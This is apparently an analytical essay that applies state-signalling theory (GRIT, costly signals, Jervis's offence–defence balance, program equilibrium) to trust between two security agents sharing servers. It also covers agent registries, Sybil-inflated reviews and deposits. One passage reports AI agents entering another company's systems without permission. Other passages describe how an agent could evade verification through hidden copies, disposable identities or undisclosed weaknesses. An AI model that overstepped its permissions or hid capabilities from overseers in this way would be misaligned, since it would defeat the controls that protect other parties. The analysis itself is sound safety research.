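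Good behaviour that A has induced is enough when A does not need to trust B any further. If the two agents only have to leave each other's servers alone, and A can quickly detect and respond to a breach, it matters little whether B is peaceful or merely prudent. The threat of retaliation must still deter B, and it will not if B expects to become so powerful that A's responses stop hurting it. A long record of induced good behaviour is not enough reason for A to give B access to its customer database.

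GRIT eventually requires this kind of larger trust, because its steps grow as B reciprocates. B's answers to the small steps show that it responds to incentives, but A should not treat them as evidence that B would keep cooperating if the incentives changed. Osgood's rule of persisting through silence partly compensates for this. B keeps receiving small steps even if it does not answer, so an answer is somewhat more informative than under tit-for-tat.

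Osgood's open-ended invitation may also help. In Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty*, the sender does not know which actions the receiver would regard as cooperative, because that depends on the receiver's preferences. They found that uncertainty on both sides encourages honest behaviour. If A specifies the response it wants, an expansionist B can simply provide it. B has a harder time imitating a peaceful agent if A leaves the choice to B and does not reveal which servers it cares about most.

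Yoder mentions two other ways to reduce the rewards of pretence. One is unconditional hedging, in which a state keeps some limited restrictions on a rising rival however well the rival behaves. A hostile rival gains less by pretending, since it will meet some opposition anyway. For example, A could refuse B any access to A's own network for a year, whatever B does on the shared servers. This would also hurt a security-seeking B, so A should explain that the restriction is temporary and not a punishment.

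A state can also withdraw from a region, so that a hostile rival has less reason to hide its aims there. Similarly, agent A could stop guarding a server of little value and watch what agent B does with it. Security engineers use a similar trap, called a honeypot, to study intruders. If B is patient and wants the customer database, it would probably leave the server alone, so the test is most likely to catch impatient aggressors.

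### Why threats are easier to make credible than reassurance

Threats can use the same four kinds of cost, but a resolved state can often send them at little cost because it won't back down and so avoids the penalty for doing so. Yoder adds that even its spending is partly recoverable, because extra troops are useful if war comes. Most of the reassuring signals that scholars have proposed instead make the sender more vulnerable, even if it is peaceful. Examples are passing up easy expansion and accepting an arms control agreement that favours the other side.

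Choosing defensive weapons can be an exception only when they are both distinguishable from offensive ones and more efficient. A peaceful state then loses nothing by choosing them, but many hostile states would choose them too, so the choice is only weak evidence of peaceful intent.

A faces a similar imbalance. Buying tools to block B's addresses makes A's threat to block B credible and also helps A against other intruders, whereas scanning less leaves A more exposed to those intruders.

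A state that is willing to fight now will be at least as willing when it is stronger, so its growing power makes its threats more credible and its reassurances less credible. In bargaining over several issues, a state that admits it cares less about one issue gains credibility on another, but a hostile sender that wants to reassure does better to hide its priorities. If A catches B probing a supplier's server, for example, an expansionist B would say it was only checking its own firm's data.

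It is less clear whether audiences punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for this than for empty threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment, set in East Asia, whose conclusion was that fear of such punishment can make assurances credible.

Firms may not need such audiences, because they can sign contracts that a court will enforce even if nobody is angry. If detection is good, a security-seeking A could then reassure B at little cost, which states mostly cannot do. But courts in some countries refuse to enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to the harm, and a penalty large enough to make up for poor detection might be that disproportionate. The contract also binds only A's firm, so it does little to reassure B if A can probe through another agent that nobody connects with the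 firm.

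## What a cost is for software that can be copied

Models of costly signals between states assume that whoever bears the cost of a signal is also the one who later keeps or breaks the promise. A government cannot start a second government under another name, but software can be copied, so one copy can bear the cost while another breaks the promise. For example, A's firm can start a second copy of A in seconds, give it an address that nobody connects with the firm, and send it to probe the servers that the first copy promised to leave alone.

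Copying also makes some risks smaller. Suppose A gives B the power to shut it down if B finds evidence of an intrusion. If B used that power, A's firm would lose only what it costs to start A again from the same files, whereas a state that gave a rival the power to destroy it would be making an enormous concession. The offer is a stronger signal if the running copy has something a new one would lack, such as a login that a supplier will not issue twice.

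Names have the same weakness, because A's firm can register a new one after ruining the old one's reputation. A single payment can also reassure everyone who hears of it, so it costs less per listener as the audience grows.

### One payment shown to many counterparts

Suppose A's firm pays c for an outside audit and publishes the result, and n other firms then lower their guard. If an expansionist A gains g from each firm it betrays, it will buy the audit whenever c is less than n × g. The audit therefore deters it only if

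c > n × g.

For example, suppose an expansionist A gains $20,000 from betraying one counterpart, and a security-seeking A gains $30,000 from peace with one. If A has one counterpart, a $25,000 audit separates the types, because only the security-seeking A would buy it. With two, the expansionist gains $40,000 and buys the audit too. With a hundred, the audit would have to cost between $2 million and $3 million to separate them. B usually does not know how many other firms have seen the audit, so it cannot tell whether the price was high enough.

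If A has to pay separately for each counterpart, the result no longer depends on n. At $25,000 each, an expansionist A loses $5,000 on every counterpart. B can arrange this by asking for a signal that is useless to anyone else, such as a deposit that only B can claim after a breach. B should not keep an ordinary fee itself, because it would then have a financial reason to keep frightening its neighbours.

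Charging per counterpart does not help when a betrayal is worth more to an aggressor than peace is to an honest agent. Any fee that stops the aggressor will also stop the honest agent, however many counterparts there are.

One deposit can cover several counterparts if it is large enough. In the previous section's example, a theft was worth 20 and a third party would trace it to A a quarter of the time, so the deposit had to be at least 80. If A had ten counterparts, ten separate deposits would total 800. A's firm could instead make one deposit and lose all of it if the third party traces any theft. If A robbed all ten, it would gain 200 and, if the chances of detection are independent, escape only about 6 per cent of the time, so a deposit of about 212 would be enough to deter it. But if A made a deposit of 80 for its first counterpart and showed the same deposit to nine more, it would profit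 from robbing all ten.

The shared deposit ties up less money than the separate ones, but an honest agent loses all of it if the third party wrongly blames that agent just once. If the third party has a 2 per cent chance per counterpart of wrongly blaming A, an honest A can expect to lose about 39 from the shared deposit and 16 from the separate ones.

A single act of restraint can also reassure many counterparts. If B leaves A's server alone and fifty other firms hear about it, an expansionist B has given up one target for a chance at fifty. Those firms should therefore give B's restraint less weight than an equal sacrifice made towards each of them.

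### What an agent could lose

The table compares five things that A could give up or put at risk.

| What A gives up or risks | Who bears the loss | Can the sender recover it? | Does it cost an aggressor more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Whoever pays for the machines | No | No, and it may cost less if the aggressor uses stolen machines |
| Money staked or in escrow | The principal | Yes, by keeping the peace | Yes, if someone detects a breach and traces it |
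| Reputation | Whoever earns money from the name | Partly, by rebuilding it or buying another name | Only if the name is worth more than the betrayal |
| Forgone opportunities | The principal | No | Yes, unless a copy takes the opportunity under another name |
| Something the principal owns | The principal | Yes, if the holder returns it | Yes, if a breach leads to its loss |

A can prove that it has spent computation by solving a puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check, as the computers that maintain Bitcoin do. Like the audit fee in the previous section, this sunk cost is weak evidence of what A wants, but it can limit how many names one operator creates. If each new name has to solve a puzzle costing $1, an operator pays $10,000 for ten thousand names. B would need to write a new puzzle for each name and include the name in it, or the operator could reuse one solution for all of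 them.

In Kydd's model, forgone opportunities distinguish trustworthy types from untrustworthy ones. But B can pause its scanning and lose nothing if an unnamed copy continues from other addresses. A should therefore check for probing of the server from any source, not only from B. If A chooses the hours of the pause at random and unexplained probing rises during those hours, B may be moving its scans. A fall in total probing is better evidence of restraint than a pause by B alone, though other intruders' activity will make it hard to interpret.

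An agent can avoid much of the trouble with copies by putting at risk something that belongs to its principal. A thousand copies of A have one firm behind them, and that firm has one customer database and one court record. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that an agent, including one created by another agent, should enter a market only after someone has tied its cryptographic identity to a verified legal owner. It also proposes that an agent place a bond in escrow before accepting high-consequence tasks, and lose the bond if an independent AI overseer finds its actions malicious or negligent.

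They proposed this design but did not test it. Its strength depends on what the legal owner has to lose, because an operator can set up a company with no assets and abandon it as easily as it could abandon a name. B would learn more from a check that A's owner has enough money or business to pay for a breach.

### Newcomers and their dues

Economists studied disposable names before software agents used them. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large population whose members repeatedly meet random partners and can change their names at will. If everyone treats newcomers as well as members with good reputations, a cheat can escape a bad reputation by changing names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members before being treated well. Friedman and Resnick proved that, if players occasionally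 make mistakes, no other equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation.

Suppose a newcomer must cooperate for one round while its partner defects. With the payoffs from the first section, an established expansionist agent that stays honest earns 1 + 1 = 2 over two rounds. If it cheats and then returns under a new name, it earns 2 − 1 = 1. This one-round requirement is enough to deter it from cheating, provided that it expects to keep playing.

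Copying raises the dues needed to deter cheating. In Friedman and Resnick's game each player has one partner at a time, so an agent gives up its ordinary business while paying dues. An operator with many copies can keep its main agent at work while a spare pays the dues. The spare loses 1, then gains 2 by cheating, and the operator discards it with a profit of 1. Removing that profit takes two rounds of dues. In general, the dues for a throwaway identity have to match the full gain from cheating.

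Dues also have to be real losses. If B trusted any name older than a year, an operator could register a thousand names today, and B would trust all of them a year later.

This protection also lowers the payoffs of honest agents. With the same payoffs as before, a security-seeking newcomer gets −1 instead of 2 in each round of dues, and its established partner gets 1 instead of 2, so together they lose 8 points over two rounds. Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees as an alternative, which let members trust newcomers at once but exclude those who expect to gain little. They also considered free names that each person can obtain only once. For software, an issuer would have to limit names to one per principal, because under a limit of one per agent, each copy could get its own name.

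### What the agent registries contain

Agents can already acquire names and reputations without anyone's permission through ERC-8004, a protocol for registering agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered record, and its Reputation Registry stores feedback about it. A third registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and feedback records on three blockchains from the protocol's launch in early 2026 to 13 May 2026. They found no working deployment of the third registry.

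| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

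Most registered identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had never pointed to a registration file, and 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of the agents. This alone is not evidence of fraud, because reserving a name before using it is legitimate and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. But the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many parties are behind them.

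The reviews are more worrying because some may come from Sybil identities, which are many apparent agents or users run by one operator. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from a common source. A shared funder suggests a single operator but does not prove it, because one service can fund unrelated people. Xiong and colleagues also found that the largest groups moved through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent judgement.

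The protocol forbids an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can do so from another wallet. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of the feedback records contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so they gave no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

A bad score was as easy to produce as a good one. The registry's summary function averages the scores, and a score may be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Limiting scores to 100 would prevent that attack, but one perfect score would still raise the median agent's average above 90.

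A purchased review is a signal that the buyer pays for once and every later client can see. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the median cost of moving a score, so an operator could profit by deceiving very few clients. Both amounts are tiny, however, and the study did not establish that manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money. It also provides no evidence on whether the operators would attack a network. But it is good evidence that agent A should ignore B's average score in such a registry.

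An aggressor might also buy an identity with a good reputation. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, so the agent behind a record can change while the record stays the same. B would need to check when the identity was last transferred and discount anything that happened before then.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per address. A registry could group reviewers by funding source or verified identity and cap what each group contributes. It could also require evidence of a real interaction and make influence cost more when more money depends on the score. They did not build or test such a system, and an operator that knew the rule could use separate funding sources, though that would still cost more than opening wallets.

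### When a good name becomes worth betraying

An agent that earned its reputation honestly, without fake reviews, may still choose to cheat and lose it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles its clients' money. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or take part of the money and restart with very little reputation. A better reputation brings more clients, which gives the agent more future income to protect but also more money to steal.

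Their conditions are simplest when reputation changes slowly and the agent has posted no stake. In one of their numerical examples, the agent earns a fee of 6 per cent of the money it handles and can steal 70 per cent. If next period's income is worth 0.9 of this period's, future fees are worth 0.06 / (1 − 0.9), or 60 per cent of one period's volume. This is less than the 70 per cent the agent could steal, so betrayal becomes more tempting as reputation grows. If next period's income is worth 0.95 of this period's, future fees are worth 120 per cent, and a growing reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest.

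An operator that plans to discard a name soon puts little value on the fees that name could earn later. A long record of good conduct may give that operator more clients to rob. A patient operator running a lasting business has an incentive to keep behaving well.

The model also separates losing a name from losing the record attached to it. With the value of future business held fixed, betrayal is more tempting if an agent keeps part of its record than if it must start from nothing. Switching to a new name therefore still hurts an agent when rebuilding its record takes years, but judging by the registry figures, rebuilding may currently take one transaction.

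A stake can impose a loss on an agent that steals, even when discarding its name does not. In the model, the agent must lock up a share of the money it handles, which it forfeits if it steals. The stake grows with the agent's business, so the agent cannot cover an unlimited number of clients with one fixed deposit. Suppose a name's operator cares only about the present period, re-entry costs 5 per cent of the volume, and locking up a unit of money costs 0.05 per period. A stake of about 62 per cent of the volume then makes theft no better than one period of honest work.

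Honest agents bear the cost of locking up money in every period, whereas a thief forfeits the stake once. Let a be the cost per period of locking up one unit, and β the value today of one unit of income next period. If a is less than 1 − β, a larger stake always reduces the temptation to steal. With a = 0.05 and β = 0.9, for example, staying honest costs 0.5 per unit of stake over the long run, and stealing forfeits 1. With β = 0.96, staying honest costs 1.25. A larger stake can then make stealing more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, though Gatta and colleagues show that it does not widen the range of reputations at which stealing is profitable, as long as a is below the fee.

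Honest work loses money if the stake's running cost exceeds the fee. Suppose locking up a unit costs 0.10 per period and the required stake is 65 per cent of the volume. The agent then pays 0.065 to earn 0.06 for each unit of volume. In this "over-staking" regime, a higher stake might encourage the betrayals it was meant to prevent, but the paper only sketches this case and leaves the analysis for later work. A stake therefore can't be judged by its size alone. Interest on the locked money would reduce the burden on honest agents and leave the penalty for theft unchanged.

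The model is theoretical and assumes that someone identifies every theft. If some thefts were missed, the stake and its running cost would both have to rise.

### Fresh identities and the first step of GRIT

GRIT is especially exposed to new names because its initiator makes the first concession to a party with no record of cooperating. In the earlier example, A's opening step put 0.1 at risk, and A stopped after three unanswered steps, losing 0.3. If one operator presents a thousand new names and A does this with each, A loses 300. A complete successful series earns A 3.0, so A would need a hundred of them to recover. If every genuine newcomer answers immediately, A breaks even with ten fake names for each genuine one.

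The stopping rule cannot prevent this because it only limits how much A loses to each name, and the operator can create unlimited names. A needs a limit on its total loss to strangers.

A can limit its risk most easily by making one opening step towards everybody. It can announce that it will leave a particular server alone for a week and invite any agent to respond. A risks 0.1 whether the announcement reaches ten names or ten thousand. This works well for a pause in scanning, but not for concessions that A has to make separately, such as giving each newcomer access to a log.

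For separate concessions, A can set a budget. Suppose the budget starts at 1.0, covers both past losses and steps not yet answered, and grows by half of what A gains from partners that reciprocate. A's losses to strangers can then never exceed 1.0 plus half those gains. A budget of 1.0 that refilled every week would allow a loss of 52 a year.

A budget can shut out honest newcomers, though. An intruder could fill all ten places with fake names and leave a peaceful B waiting. A can reduce this risk by charging each newcomer a nonrefundable entry fee of at least 0.1 for an opening step of 0.1. If the step is worth no more to an intruder than it costs A, the intruder gains nothing by taking it under a new name. B pays the same fee, much like Friedman and Resnick's dues, but earns it back through cooperation if the cooperation lasts.

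Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, built a payment system that combines an entry fee with a cap on the total at risk. Each agent sets how much it is willing to have at risk with another, which the system calls capacity. A payment goes through only if a chain of agents connects the payer to the seller with enough unused capacity at every link. The system reserves that capacity until the payer reports the outcome. A good report releases it and creates a direct link between the payer and the seller, while a bad report removes it permanently. A new seller can get its first capacity from a trusted starting agent by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity.

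If honest agents A and C each extend 10 to a dishonest B, they risk at most 20 at any one time. B can create any number of identities and have them praise one another, but every payment from A or C still has to pass through those two links. The reservation also stops two payments from relying on the same capacity at once, which is how AgentValve prevents an aggressor from showing one pledge to many victims.

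In a test with 10,000 synthetic identities, the amount at risk stayed at the level set for one identity. Two simpler rules, based on everyone's positive feedback, put 10,000 times as much at risk. The test confirms that the prototype follows its design, but it used constructed attacks, with no real adversary trying to get honest agents to extend more capacity.

The cap also limits only the amount at risk at any one moment. If a buyer does not notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system restores the seller's capacity and the seller can defraud someone again. Good reports raise the cap, so a patient aggressor can earn a higher cap before it cheats. A short deadline would be dangerous for A, which may take months to discover an intrusion.

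The cap also limits honest strangers. In a small network that Zhang and colleagues derived from real Ethereum transactions, 44 per cent of sampled payments had no set of links with enough capacity to carry them. In a young market, many honest agents will have nobody to vouch for them, so a system that refuses unknown parties will refuse them too.

A could apply the same idea without a blockchain. Suppose the hosting company introduces new agents to A, and A limits its total concessions to those agents to 0.5. A thousand fake names from that company could then take no more than 0.5 in total. The company would also have a reason to check its customers, because one dishonest customer could use up the allowance that the others need.

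Somebody still has to hold deposits, judge breaches and decide which names belong to the same party. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. On the shared servers, A and B are closest to the second case. The hosting company knows which account pays for each machine, so it can hold one deposit per customer instead of one per agent. On the open internet, an automatic contract could hold the money, but it would still need a trustworthy report of who had broken in.

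## Showing peaceful intent by limiting what an agent can do

A deposit deters a break-in only if somebody can trace the break-in to the right firm. A's firm can rely less on tracing by limiting what A can do, so that B has less to fear. The military equivalent is a state whose forces can defend its own territory but cannot take anyone else's. Whether such limits reassure a rival depends on two conditions that Jervis set out in 1978.

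### Telling defence from attack

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Jervis divided it into two questions: how much a state must spend on defence to cancel each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. The first mainly affects arms races, while an advantage for striking first makes a crisis dangerous. For A, the questions are how much patching it takes to offset B's spending on intrusion, and whether A can safely let B move first.

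Distinguishability is how well an observer can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. Jervis thought that an advantage for the defence only eases the security dilemma, but that the dilemma almost disappears if the weapons that protect a state are useless for attack.

Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued about whether anyone could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that a blurred border does not prevent people from recognising the land on either side of it. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. He counted fortifications and warning systems as almost purely defensive, and heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns as especially useful to an attacker.

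But even a defensive weapon can help an aggressor. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected Central European countries to change their policies once German forts kept France out. So if B hardens its own network, A should not conclude that B is peaceful, because an intruder would also want protection from retaliation.

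### Agent A in Jervis's four worlds

The two conditions combine into four worlds, and A has a different way to reassure B in each of them.

| World | Jervis's description | What A can do to reassure B | What A risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence ahead, tools look alike | Doubly dangerous | Agree to very short pauses while the hosting company watches both agents | B breaks in during a pause |
| Defence ahead, tools look alike | A dilemma, but both sides may be secure | Scan much less than it could | Little, if its servers are well patched |
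| Offence ahead, tools look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Switch to tools that only defend | The tools fail against a determined intruder |
| Defence ahead, tools look different | Doubly stable | Make the same switch | Almost nothing |

Jervis thought that Europe before the First World War resembled the most dangerous world. For A, this would be a network in which intruders exploit a new weakness within minutes, patches take days, and the same scanner serves both attack and defense. Each agent then has a reason to probe first. Jervis wrote that inspection helps, as does dividing one large exchange into several small ones, although even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful.

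When defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive tools look alike, the amount of activity still gives evidence of intent. In early 1939 Neville Chamberlain told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it would want more arms. If A needs a hundred scans a day to protect its firm and runs ten thousand, B can ask the same question. But Jervis warned that a state may build too many arms because it is frightened.

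Jervis expected states to get a warning when offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, because an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. Software removes most of that warning. B could download an intrusion tool and use it within a minute, so A would have to watch B's traffic continuously instead of occasionally checking which tools B has.

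The balance between offence and defence may vary across the servers A uses. On its own firm's machines, A can see all the traffic and apply patches itself, so defence may well have the advantage. On a shared server that a supplier is slow to patch, an intruder with a new method of attack may have the advantage.

### Glaser's case and Montgomery's objection

Investing mainly in defensive technology is a costly signal, an argument Yoder and Haynes credit to Glaser, among others. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, Glaser (2003) treats restraint as self-interest. A rational state that wants security should consider all the ways to get it, including holding back its forces so as not to frighten others, and joining institutions that provide information and signal benign motives. Glaser adds in *Rational Theory of International Politics* that what a state knows about its rival's motives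 can matter as much as military capability.

Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, objected that Glaser's theory is normative, meaning it describes what states should do and does not explain what they do. This is less of a drawback for software, because A's designers can build A to follow the theory's advice.

Montgomery (2006) argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to show its motives, an objection that also applies to software. He argued that a defensive advantage does not solve this problem, because it encourages every state to adopt defensive forces, so a peaceful state has to make a large concession to stand out. He concluded that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

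Suppose A's firm can replace A's general tools with purely defensive ones, and B's goodwill is worth $100,000 a year to the firm whether or not A is peaceful.

| Balance | Effect of the switch on A's losses from intruders | What an expansionist A gives up in break-ins | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ahead | Saves $50,000 | $20,000 | Both types |
| Neutral | None | $200,000 | Only a security-seeking A |
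| Offence ahead | Costs $300,000 | $500,000 | Neither type |

B learns A's type only when neither offence nor defence has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, both types would switch even without B's goodwill. If offence has the advantage, even a peaceful A would lose more by switching than it would gain from B's goodwill.

On Kydd's model, however, a signal may be worth sending even if it is not completely safe. If offence is slightly ahead, so that the switch costs A $60,000 in extra intrusions and an expansionist A would also give up $250,000 from break-ins, only a security-seeking A switches. It ends up $40,000 better off, though more exposed than before. Montgomery's condition is therefore too strict a test of whether reassurance is worthwhile, but a reasonable test of whether it is safe, which should matter more to a firm that one intrusion could ruin.

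Software agents can also limit themselves more narrowly than armies can. A can give up its access to B's machines while keeping everything it uses against other intruders, which avoids much of the exposure that worried Montgomery.

Some scholars doubt that the offence–defence balance matters as much as Jervis thought. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers always face the dilemma and almost invariably compete. If so, states gain little from being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. But his theory is about great powers with no authority above them, whereas A and B share a hosting company that can suspend either one.

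In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, but they do worse at intermediate balances than when offence has a large advantage. If they do worst near a neutral balance, states may most need Montgomery's safe reassurance under the same conditions that make it possible.

### Limits that A could accept

The table lists limits roughly from weak to strong. It applies Jervis's distinction to A by analogy, without experimental evidence.

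| Limit on A | What B can check | What defence A loses |
|---|---|---|
| No scanning outside its own network | That requests from A's known addresses have stopped | Early warning of attacks that come through suppliers |
| Read-only tools | A's account settings on shared servers, if the hosting company shows them | The ability to isolate an infected machine or fix a weakness there |
| Rate limits | The number of requests in its own logs and the hosting company's | Speed, when a new weakness appears |
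| Published permission scopes (lists of what A's accounts may do and where) | The list, against the records of whoever grants the access | Flexibility, and some secrecy about where A is not looking |
| A missing capability, such as writing working attack code | Only whether tests fail to bring it out | The ability to test its own firm's defences by attacking them |
| Hardware limits, such as a network link that carries data only one way | The device, if A's firm allows an inspection, but not other connections | The ability to lift the limit in an emergency |

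An agent that stops all outside scans comes closest to having only what Jervis called purely defensive weapons, which can keep others out but can't enter their territory. States have limited their reach in a similar way. Under the naval agreements that began in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each became less able to attack near the other's home territory.

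Staying inside its own network suits A only if its firm has nothing to protect elsewhere. After the First World War, France had promised to defend allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only by attacking Germany. A France strong enough to keep that promise was therefore also a potential danger to Germany. Similarly, if A's firm has agreed to help protect a supplier, A cannot stay inside its own network.

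Read-only tools reassure B about sabotage but not about theft, since an intruder can steal data just by reading it.

A rate limit on total requests can hurt a defender more than an intruder. Suppose a new weakness appears and A needs 20 requests to check each of 5,000 machines, or 100,000 in total. Under a cap of 1,000 requests an hour, the check takes more than four days, while an intruder who needs 2,000 requests to break into one machine finishes in two hours. If the cap is instead 20 requests an hour to any one machine, A can finish in an hour and the intruder needs about four days. An intruder could still accept the delay or spread its requests over several addresses.

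### Why permissions are easier to read than capabilities

Finding a weakness takes the same work whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. An agent A that is good at protecting its own firm's servers therefore knows much of what it would need to attack agent B's. If B tests A and finds it skilled at discovering weaknesses, B learns little about A's intentions, because A's firm would want that skill for defence in any case.

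Permissions are more informative because they specify where A can use its skill. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the back, so that they could not start a fight. The guns were ordinary, but their position made them defensive. Similarly, A could keep all its skill at finding weaknesses but hold logins that work only on its own firm's machines. B can check which machines those logins open without knowing how capable A is.

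An agent's behaviour is also easier to interpret if it has published its scope. In the first section's example, A's trust in B fell only from 0.6 to 0.43 when B widened its scanning, because peaceful agents do that too. Suppose B had first published a scope that excludes the shared servers. In any month, a security-seeking B has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it by accident, and an expansionist B has a 50 per cent chance of breaking it. If A notices every breach and starts with trust of 0.6, a breach in the first month cuts its trust to about 0.06, and a month without one raises it to about 0.75.

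But limiting an agent's permissions does not make a break-in impossible, because the agent may get past them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. A limit on permissions is therefore strongest when something outside the agent enforces it, such as a firewall that the agent cannot change.

### Foreclosure guarantees

A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make a break-in impossible. Patell and Guest distinguish guarantees about an AI system's capabilities from guarantees about its propensities, or what it would do if asked. With a capability limit, agent A could not write attack code, while with a propensity limit it could but would refuse, even if its own firm ordered it to.

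Capability limits and propensity limits are both difficult to achieve. Dangerous capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, so a developer would have to remove them deliberately. Removing them would also take away skills that A uses for defence. A propensity limit would let A keep those skills, but Patell and Guest call reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem, because users keep finding ways to get AI systems to do what their developers forbade. A's firm might also retrain A so that it no longer refuses.

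Armies offer an older example of a limit on propensity. Jervis noted that soldiers who believe only defensive wars are just would fight badly, or not at all, in a war of conquest. Between the world wars, the French made this argument about their citizen army, and the Germans disagreed. B would have a similar difficulty with an agent that promises to refuse, because B cannot see how the agent would respond to an order that nobody has given yet.

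Patell and Guest also discuss active shields, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The equivalent for A would be a tool that can probe an address only after the hosting company has confirmed an attack from it. The main technical problem is turning aggression into a signal that a machine can recognise. An expansionist agent would also try to fake that signal, so the hosting company would have to check that an attack really came from the address in its logs.

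Any guarantee must also cover what the AI produces, because a powerful system could help invent technologies that its owner then uses without it. A, for example, might produce a list of weaknesses in widely used software. Even if A refuses to attack anyone, a person at its firm could use the list to do so. Patell and Guest observe that a guarantee broad enough to prevent this might also block useful research.

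A could deal with part of this problem by reporting each weakness to the software's maker. Once the maker publishes a fix and B installs it, A can no longer use the weakness against B, and B can confirm this itself. Reporting gives up a means of attack, which is a loss to an expansionist A but almost none to a security-seeking one. But B sees only the weaknesses A reports, so an expansionist A could report most of them and keep one secret.

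### Checking for what is not there

Patell and Guest argue that a foreclosure guarantee works only if rivals are confident that the AI systems they know about have the promised limits and that no other highly capable systems exist. Tests can show that an agent has a capability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the agent lacks it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the agent may have concealed it. Secrecy also makes testing harder, because A's firm will not want B to examine A closely enough to learn how its defences work.

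Ruling out undeclared systems is harder for A and B than for states, because a hidden second copy of A would need only one rented machine. States would be looking for secret data centres capable of training a powerful model, and Patell and Guest suggest that ruling those out might already require rivals to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

Suppose B's trust in A is 0.6 and every expansionist firm would keep a hidden second agent. If B inspects A and finds it harmless, B's trust stays at 0.6, because A would pass under either kind of firm. If B can also search for hidden agents, and the search finds one half the time when there is one, a search that finds nothing raises B's trust to 0.75. In the earlier example, where the upgrade was certain and a break-in was worth 20, B needed trust of 0.95 to leave A alone. The search would have to find about 92 per cent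 of hidden agents to raise B's trust that far.

Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that the technology for checking what an AI system can do or is inclined to do was "relatively nascent". They also cited a 2025 estimate that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms on AI chips that could enforce limits on the systems running on them, might take "several years" to develop. B could already count requests in its logs or ask a hosting company about A's permissions, but it could not reliably confirm that A lacked a skill.

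People with inside access can fill some of the gap, as the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI were beginning to do later that year. But both companies restricted the evaluators' access, which would make it hard for them to rule out a system that nobody had told them about.

Patell and Guest point out that a limit need not be perfect to change a rival's calculations, as long as an attack would probably fail. A can therefore ask the hosting company to put limits on the servers themselves, so that they apply to every agent, including undeclared ones. If those limits cut the chance of a successful break-in to a quarter, the trust B needs falls from 0.95 to 0.8, and the search has to find only about 63 per cent of hidden agents.

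## Letting the other agent read one's decision rule

Limits on A's permissions show B what A cannot reach. A can also show B how it will choose among its remaining options by publishing its decision rule, the program that decides whether it scans. If the program is short, B can read it and run it on any case it likes. Governments have no real equivalent, because a rival can read a government's published doctrine but cannot test in advance whether the government will follow it in a crisis.

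Letting another agent read one's decision rule can be a credible signal without being a costly one. Publishing a program is almost as easy for A as saying "I mean no harm", but if the program really controls A, an expansionist A that publishes a peaceful rule has to follow it.

### Programs that compare texts

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A shared computer lets each program read the other's text, runs both, and takes their outputs as the moves. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

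His main example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Suppose A and B are both expansionist and both submit this program. With the payoffs from the first section, each earns 1. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B earns at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, even between two agents that would exploit each other if they could.

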